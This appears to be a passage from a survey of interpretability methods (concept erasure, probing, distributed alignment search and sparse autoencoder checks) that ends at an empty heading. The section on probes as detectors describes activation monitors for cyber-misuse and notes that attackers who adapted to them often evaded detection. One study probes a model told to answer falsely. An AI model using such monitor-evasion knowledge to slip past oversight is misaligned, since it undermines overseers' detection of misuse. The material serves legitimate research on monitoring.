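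Jiang tested five small architectures on two tasks that require keeping track of a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s. After one direction was removed, new probes could still read the state, so the small drop in performance (at most 4.9%) did not show that the networks hardly needed it. When Jiang removed more directions, up to 100, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their performance above chance in nine of the ten cases. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced performance by at most 3.9%. Training one new probe after an ablation takes little compute and can show that the removal was incomplete.

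### Erasure in one step

Removing hundreds of directions can also damage the model regardless of what those directions encode. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more economical method, least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a theorem: a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the activations exactly when every class has the same mean activation vector. The average score that a linear classifier gives to a class depends only on the class's mean. With a convex loss, such as the usual cross-entropy, variation around that average can't reduce the loss. If all the means coincide, the best weights are therefore zero. LEACE makes the means coincide with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance:

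h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the subspace where the rescaled activations covary with the labels. In Jiang's example, the class means differ along (1, 1), so LEACE removes both copies of y at once.

To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The two methods also gave different results for where the concept matters. Erasing it with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, and erasing it with LEACE did the most at layer 11, while probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

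Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated half of the original amnesic experiment. With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, so the original conclusion didn't hold for those two. With LEACE, targeted removal did more harm for all three concepts they tested, but word prediction fell by only 7 points for grammatical relations, 23 for fine parts of speech and 4 for coarse ones, compared with 85, 80 and 21 with INLP. BERT does seem to use these concepts, but most of the damage with INLP came from the method.

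*LEACE* also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger models. The loss of LLaMA 13B rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.66. An older eraser that also blocks linear probes raised it to 3.26, worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Even when an eraser is guaranteed to block linear probes, the estimated importance of a concept depends on what else the eraser destroys.

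### What erasure takes and what it leaves

If nouns in a dataset tend to come late in the sentence, the class means differ in position as well as part of speech, and an eraser removes some of both. Training the probe more carefully doesn't solve this. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes put weight on other features even in a setup designed to favour the target concept. To check whether erasure had removed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final part. Performance recovered for most concepts, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) that if the concept and the remaining content are statistically dependent, no method can remove all of one and keep all of the other.

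Non-linear traces of a concept can also survive erasure. For example, a coordinate might be −2 or +2 when the concept is present and −1 or +1 when it is absent, with both signs equally common. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the coordinate reveals the concept perfectly. One of Jiang's networks may have relied on a similar trace. After erasure, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, where chance was 50%, but the network still solved its task.

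Simai and colleagues try to erase non-linear traces of a concept with an autoencoder that must rebuild the activations from a concept-free code and the concept's label. They prove that this works if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, but training doesn't guarantee either. Using the autoencoder in a causal test also adds another trained module with its own objective.

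Researchers can also change a concept's value, for example from singular to plural, instead of deleting the concept. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on subject–verb agreement in BERT. They used separately trained probes to measure how fully each method changed the target and how little it changed another property. Every method involved a tradeoff between these two goals, but changing the value was more reliable than deletion at every layer. Because these measurements rely on probes, they share the weaknesses of probes.

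### Newer language models

In newer models, too, a direction can predict a concept but have little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that represent the relation between a category and its members. In two Llama models, the directions it found predicted the relation and also changed the output. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the relation reasonably well but had little effect on the output.

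In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and examined a probe for truth in the model. They used an SAE to break the activations into latents, then ranked the latents by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating latents high in both rankings changed up to 27% of answers. Ablating the same number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%.

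The contrast arises partly because the researchers chose the shared latents for their influence on the answer. It was also smaller on held-out statements, at 12% against 9%. The probe ranking didn't account for how active each latent was, so it could favour latents that rarely fire. A selection that accounted for activity changed 18% of answers. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, but its readout had some relevance. Some researchers avoid labels and train directions on the effects of interventions, which has its own risks.

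### Probes as detectors

Whether the model uses the concept matters little if the aim is only detection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the model already computes the activations when it processes the request. Sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash reduced errors further.

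Detectors can fail when deployment differs from training. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so if ten tokens in a thousand score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens, which worked better on long inputs. Attackers who adapted to the probes still often evaded detection. A probe that has learned the format of its training data, as may have happened with the reasoning benchmarks, would also fail once the format changed.

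A probe that detects a concept accurately can still be a poor tool for interpreting the model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the linear readout with a small recurrent network trained on long records of AI agents at work, and reports better accuracy. Such a probe can combine evidence across many tokens, which the monitored model may never do. This helps catch misuse but makes it harder to distinguish the model's computation from the probe's.

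## Can a search for a causal direction produce a false positive?

A probe learns to predict labels, so it can settle on a direction that has no effect on the network's output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the effect itself instead. Swapping the values in a high-scoring DAS subspace between two inputs does affect the output, but it may do so by a route that the network never uses without intervention.

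### Learning a rotation

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small program. For example, if a network receives two truth values and reports whether both are true, the researcher might hypothesize that the network stores the values separately and then combines them. The base input could be (false, true) and the source input (true, true). Copying the stored first value from the source into the base changes the program's answer from false to true. If the hypothesis is right, making the matching copy inside the network should change the network's answer too.

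Geiger and colleagues give an example with two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The base input (0, 1) produces (−0.34, 0.94) and the source (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail. But the hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20°. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate again, we get (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the output changes to "true" as predicted.

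In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. Let h be the base activations, hₛ the source activations and R the rotation matrix. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros for the rest. The patched activation vector is

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRhₛ]

An optimiser adjusts R to make the program's new answer more probable, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. Swapping a single coordinate amounts to patching along one direction. In Boundless DAS, a variant introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the optimiser also learns how many coordinates to swap, by adjusting a mask with values between 0 and 1.

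### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the program. In one test by Geiger and colleagues, a small network had to decide whether two pairs both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, and (A, B, C, C) as false. The hypothesis was that the network first works out whether each pair is equal. DAS scored 100% on its training swaps, while the best match found by a brute-force search over groups of individual hidden units scored 60%.

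*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 100% for every variable means that all the swaps have the same effect in the network as in the program. This is a more demanding test than finding an indirect effect, because the program has to predict the new answer for each pair of inputs. The score is based only on outputs after a swap, so it doesn't show how the patched activations produced those outputs, or whether activations from ordinary inputs work in the same way. Some researchers still draw a stronger conclusion. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, takes a high score to mean that "the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented".

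Even a perfect score doesn't always establish what a subspace stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that scored 100% for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and split it into parts for the identities of the two words, with 97–98% accuracy. The subspace apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the small network, they looked for an object's identity inside the equality subspace and scored no better than chance, so that network does seem to have computed the relation by that point.

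Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS couldn't raise the score above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They present the experiment as evidence that DAS can't build entirely new behaviours out of random structure. But it also shows that a wide enough layer contains random structure that the search can exploit, even though the network has learned nothing. The risk is greater with unrestricted non-linear maps, which under certain assumptions can fit any algorithm to any network.

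### An effect by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how a direction can pass the test without carrying anything in the network's normal operation. Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values and an output:

h = x·(1, 0, 1)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The first hidden value varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

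Now let x = 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and patch from x′ = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5), along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two vectors have values 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, a difference of 4/√2. The patch therefore adds

(4/√2)·(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

and h becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what a perfect mediator of x would give. Yet h₃ still has its old value of 1. The extra 4 comes through h₂, which is zero on every real input. Patching h₁ and h₂ together in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so the pair has no effect as a whole although one direction within it has a full effect.

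The direction v varies through h₁ and affects the output through h₂. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. Optimising on outputs alone does not favour h₃ over v, because both give the right answer every time.

A transformer's MLP allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space have no effect on the rest of the network. Some of these dimensions still vary with the concept. The matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron activations will produce whatever signal later layers read, even if that pattern never normally occurs. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find false directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it.

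Makelov and colleagues tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which name came first, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to choose the name to copy. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but contributed little. They trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They report the average percentage by which a patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits. At 100% the logits are equal, and above 100% the other name has the higher logit.

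| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP made the network slightly more confident in the original answer, but patching one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of its preference for that answer. Removing the part of this direction that the MLP's second matrix discards eliminated most of the effect. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect after removing the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.

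Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, places, objects and templates. Subspaces of 100 dimensions gave slightly larger effects of the same kind. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with a stronger effect than before. Of these results, the last is the strongest evidence against treating the original direction as something the MLP had learned.

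Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. Patching a trained direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's unread part or patched the whole MLP. The ROME method edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's second matrix. In layers 20 to 35, they could approximate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction, which again depended on its unread part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that didn't store the fact.

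### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion", arguing mainly that good directions can fail the same test. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries x, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. It splits into a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that it reads, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1 with the second part alone, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the original effect.

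That figure depends on scaling. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives h = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and y = 5, with no loss. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. Their broader point still holds, because the read part of the false direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so the false direction also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the good direction does. The test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with one output. It is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, where the read part can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

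Wu and colleagues also argue that the directions along which activations vary need not match the directions that later layers read. In the toy network, h varies along (1, 0, 1), while the output reads along (0, 2, 1). A mismatch like this is a fact about the network's geometry, and they think interpretability methods should be able to discover it.

Moreover, the toy network has more than one correct description. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with coordinates along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, their contributions to the output are x and −x, and the network computes

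y = x − x + x

On this description, the supposedly false direction carries a real copy of x, which another copy normally cancels. Patching only one copy reveals the signal. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network but find it implausible for language models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need its own pair of cancelling signals, even an MLP with random weights.

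Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments in their reply. GPT-2 small completes about 92% of the sentences correctly, but patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers. They had seen accuracies around 85% in their own work with DAS, so they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can make a trivial change look large. If the probabilities of two names move from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%, the difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference by arguing that several components usually share a task, and that three that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

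For the facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair. Wu and colleagues object that this can only support the hypothesis that the network returns whatever answer belongs to the source, and that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name-completion experiment, which used new sentences for testing.

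The two groups agree on the central measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment, they obtained accuracies of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree on a factual question, whether the MLP contains cancelling signals, and on a question of terminology, whether a direction that controls the output in an unusual way should be called an illusion. The MLP direction is a false positive under either description for a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 normally passes on the order of the names, because the MLP as a whole doesn't pass it on.

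### Activations that the network never produces

No input to the toy network can produce (3, 2, 1), since every input gives a vector of the form (x, 0, x). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often create such impossible states. If a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes guarantee that copying coordinates between points never produces a point outside the shape. Patching individual neurons can therefore also take a network outside its normal range.

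In language models, three common methods produced larger departures from natural activations than the baseline did: adding the difference between two mean activation vectors, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. A departure is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it is a problem when it triggers a computation that doesn't occur on real inputs.

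Grant and colleagues illustrate the second case with a network that chooses class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and class B otherwise. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Real class A inputs give h = (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computed from h is zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero, so the network switches to class A because of a unit that is never active on real class A inputs. The same altered state can be harmless in one context and produce a third answer in another, so a successful test in one context doesn't show that the intervention is safe elsewhere.

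Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS's training objective that pulls each patched vector towards the average of real activation vectors that have the intended values of the program's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone cut a measure of departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on classes outside the training set. But the term penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and a small departure can still activate an unused route.

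### Planted pathways

In an ordinary language model, researchers don't know which successful patches work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each basic pathway unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b above the highest value of u·x on any of their test prompts, so the units stayed silent and the models answered as before. For each patch, Liu and Chen could then turn the pathways off and see whether the new answer depended on them.

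On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", DAS relied heavily on the planted pathways. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal behaviour, they supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of the successful DAS patches. DAS still succeeded when Liu and Chen barred it from the subspace that actually carried gender, mostly through the planted pathways. These results show that DAS readily uses an otherwise unused route when one is available. They don't show how common such routes are in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong enough to change answers.

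Many researchers check whether a patched vector lies close to natural ones. Liu and Chen tested this check on the gender task, measuring detection by AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than chance, because the wrong-mechanism patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much activations normally vary in each direction, scored from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the setting. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses Mahalanobis distance to flag suspicious patches, and these results suggest that its flags will be unreliable.

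In their own test, Liu and Chen record the range of each neuron downstream of the patch on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then repeat the patched run with every such neuron held within its range. If the new answer depends on unusual activity, its margin shrinks. The test detected the planted routes with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons behaved abnormally. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test helped in only some of these cases.

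They then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when they barred DAS from the main subspaces at the last token. This restriction makes false positives more likely, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use of DAS. The low figures for the other models are encouraging, but the test would miss many routes in which each neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual.

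### Checking a direction

Testing on new inputs is the minimum, because DAS has many trainable parameters and can overfit. It can also show that a search has failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search with Boundless DAS for the carried digit in arithmetic problems. On held-out problems, the swaps gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. But the false MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and templates, so success on similar inputs can't rule out that a direction works through a route the model doesn't normally use. A harder test is to try the direction on other tasks that should involve the same variable. In Grant and colleagues' synthetic experiments, rotations that moved activations further from natural ones tended to transfer less well.

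An average score can also hide systematic failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds a step after DAS that swaps the variable between every pair of inputs in a sample and links two inputs if the swap works both ways. Groups of closely linked inputs show where the hypothesis holds, and the remaining inputs show where it doesn't. This helps limit the scope of a claim, though a swap that works both ways may still work through the wrong causal pathway.

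Comparing the direction with the whole layer reveals the false positive in GPT-2, since the direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer had an effect of −8%. If the whole layer has no effect, the researcher needs independent evidence that it contains cancelling signals before claiming that a direction inside it carries the variable. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because a signal at that position must pass through it, whereas the real signal can bypass a patch in the middle of an MLP.

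The researcher should also check that the part of the direction that later layers read varies on natural inputs. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found a second direction without training on outputs. They calculated which change in the activations would most shift the attention of the three name-copying heads. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction from DAS, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Both directions clearly separated the two name orders on ordinary sentences, and patching the second one reduced the logit difference by 111.5%. This agreement is much better evidence than a high score from DAS alone, because it connects the direction to the heads that use it.

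An intervention may also change the output by causing general damage to the activations, and a control at another position can help rule this out. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at one token changed a model's stated confidence, while interventions at the next token shifted the activations by a similar amount but had a markedly different effect. This difference is unlikely to come from general damage, but it could come from a hidden pathway at the first token. Random weights in the layer, as in the GPT-2 experiment, provide a null model for the search itself.

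## Are sparse autoencoder features found in the model or made by the autoencoder?

Unlike distributed alignment search, a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't trained on the network's output. It can reconstruct a layer's activations accurately and still divide them into pieces that the later layers don't use.

### The training objective

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list of latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns z into a reconstruction ĥ:

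z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the basic version, σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Latent j is active when h matches row j of W_enc closely enough. It then adds column j of W_dec, a unit vector, to the reconstruction. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as h has coordinates, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active at once.

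Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over many activation vectors. Several newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each activation vector and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some vectors can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

The training loss does not measure how the later layers use h. Suppose that h varies along two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 9 along a and 1 along b, and that the later layers depend only on b. An SAE that captures only a accounts for 90% of the variance but removes everything the output depends on. It still has a lower training loss than an SAE that captures only b, which would leave the output unchanged but account for 10% of the variance.

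The case for SAEs therefore depends on an indirect argument. If a network builds its activations by adding up a few feature directions at a time, the sparsest accurate description of them might use those same directions.

### Planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with as many latents as features and a target of 20 latents active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

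In the easier setting, every feature was equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200.

In the more realistic setting, some features occurred in 6% of activation vectors and others in 3 per million. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. At these frequencies, the most common tenth of the features produces about 63% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest.

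The TopK result in the easier setting shows that sparse reconstruction can recover true features. But in that setting the activations really were sparse sums, and the researchers knew how many features there were and how many were active. Researchers know none of this about a real network. TopK's advantage may also be limited to artificial data. It persisted on a benchmark with correlated features, but when Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on a language model, TopK was as hard to distinguish from a partly random SAE as the other designs were.

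### SAEs with random parts

Those partly random SAEs come in three versions. The frozen-decoder version fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the encoder. The frozen-encoder version randomly sets the pattern each latent responds to and keeps it fixed, training only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder version lets the decoder directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

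The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at once, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how well the best single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as the language of a text; chance is 0.5. The editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether swapping latents changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

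| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best partly random SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability, which measures how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that partly random SAEs match trained ones on the standard tests.

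This summary is too strong because it uses the best of the three versions on each test. The editing score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a bad one there.

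The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are less random than they sound. A unit vector d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, a real feature f is almost certainly close to perpendicular to r, so training can set u ≈ f and give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f. Without training, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

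Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen latent is free to align exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match but not a large learned component. When they tightened the limit to a cosine similarity of 0.95, the editing score was still 0.68, but the learned component can have a length of √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31, which is 15 times the typical overlap between two random directions in this space.

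The encoder determines which inputs make a latent fire, and the latent's interpretability score depends on those inputs. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so it isn't surprising that people can interpret its latents. The relevant comparison is the SAE with a frozen encoder, where only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The experiment is still a serious problem for the benchmarks. An SAE whose directions must stay far from any true feature can score highly, so a high score doesn't show that the directions are right. Full training still improved results in most of the comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues ran. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict on SAEs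 themselves.

### SAEs on random networks

One can also randomise the network and train the SAE normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, and measured how well each description identified the tokens on which its latent fired.

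In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. They differed clearly in the smallest, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. The descriptions therefore picked up something real, but it came from the text and not from anything the network had learned.

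A random network still treats the same token consistently, so an SAE can find a latent for the word "the" in it. Latents from the randomised networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. A description such as "fires on 'the'" may be correct for a random network, so the SAE hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a high average score can't show that a latent reflects learned computation.

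### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one-to-one and counted a pair as a match only if both its encoder and decoder vectors agreed closely. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents had a match. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

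Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of latents found in only one of them. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one were still missing from the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, though one would expect them to overlap more if SAEs converged on a complete list of features as they grew. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE was almost unrelated, so anyone who had trained only that SAE would not have found this latent.

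In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study what changes between runs. On average, a latent had a match pointing in nearly the same direction in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. This is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the dictionary was smaller and latents were matched without considering the encoder. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

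GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the reconstruction and passed the result through the rest of the model. Deleting unstable latents raised the loss much less than deleting stable ones, even though they deleted four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those fire. Unstable latents also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

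The unstable latents pointed in different directions in each run but together covered nearly the same subspace, so even they weren't arbitrary. To explain this, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well. A real feature can therefore fail to reappear, though they don't claim that crowding explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

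More training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost none, but they explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). TopK and BatchTopK were equally stable, although TopK had recovered far more of the planted features in the other study. Researchers therefore can't use stability as a substitute for recovery.

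When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but some latents still received high interpretability scores. Stability was therefore better than interpretability scores at distinguishing a trained model from a random one, so it is worth checking whether a latent reappears.

Ghosh and colleagues found that close matches to a reference SAE became much more common with more training data, but interpretability scores showed no such trend. Some SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored higher than the reference, which was trained on 500 million. Choosing activations that were far apart raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, though it generally made reconstruction worse.

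Their matching figures are probably too high. In two of their three published examples, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, this is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs that differed in both starting weights and amount of data would presumably agree less.

### Larger dictionaries

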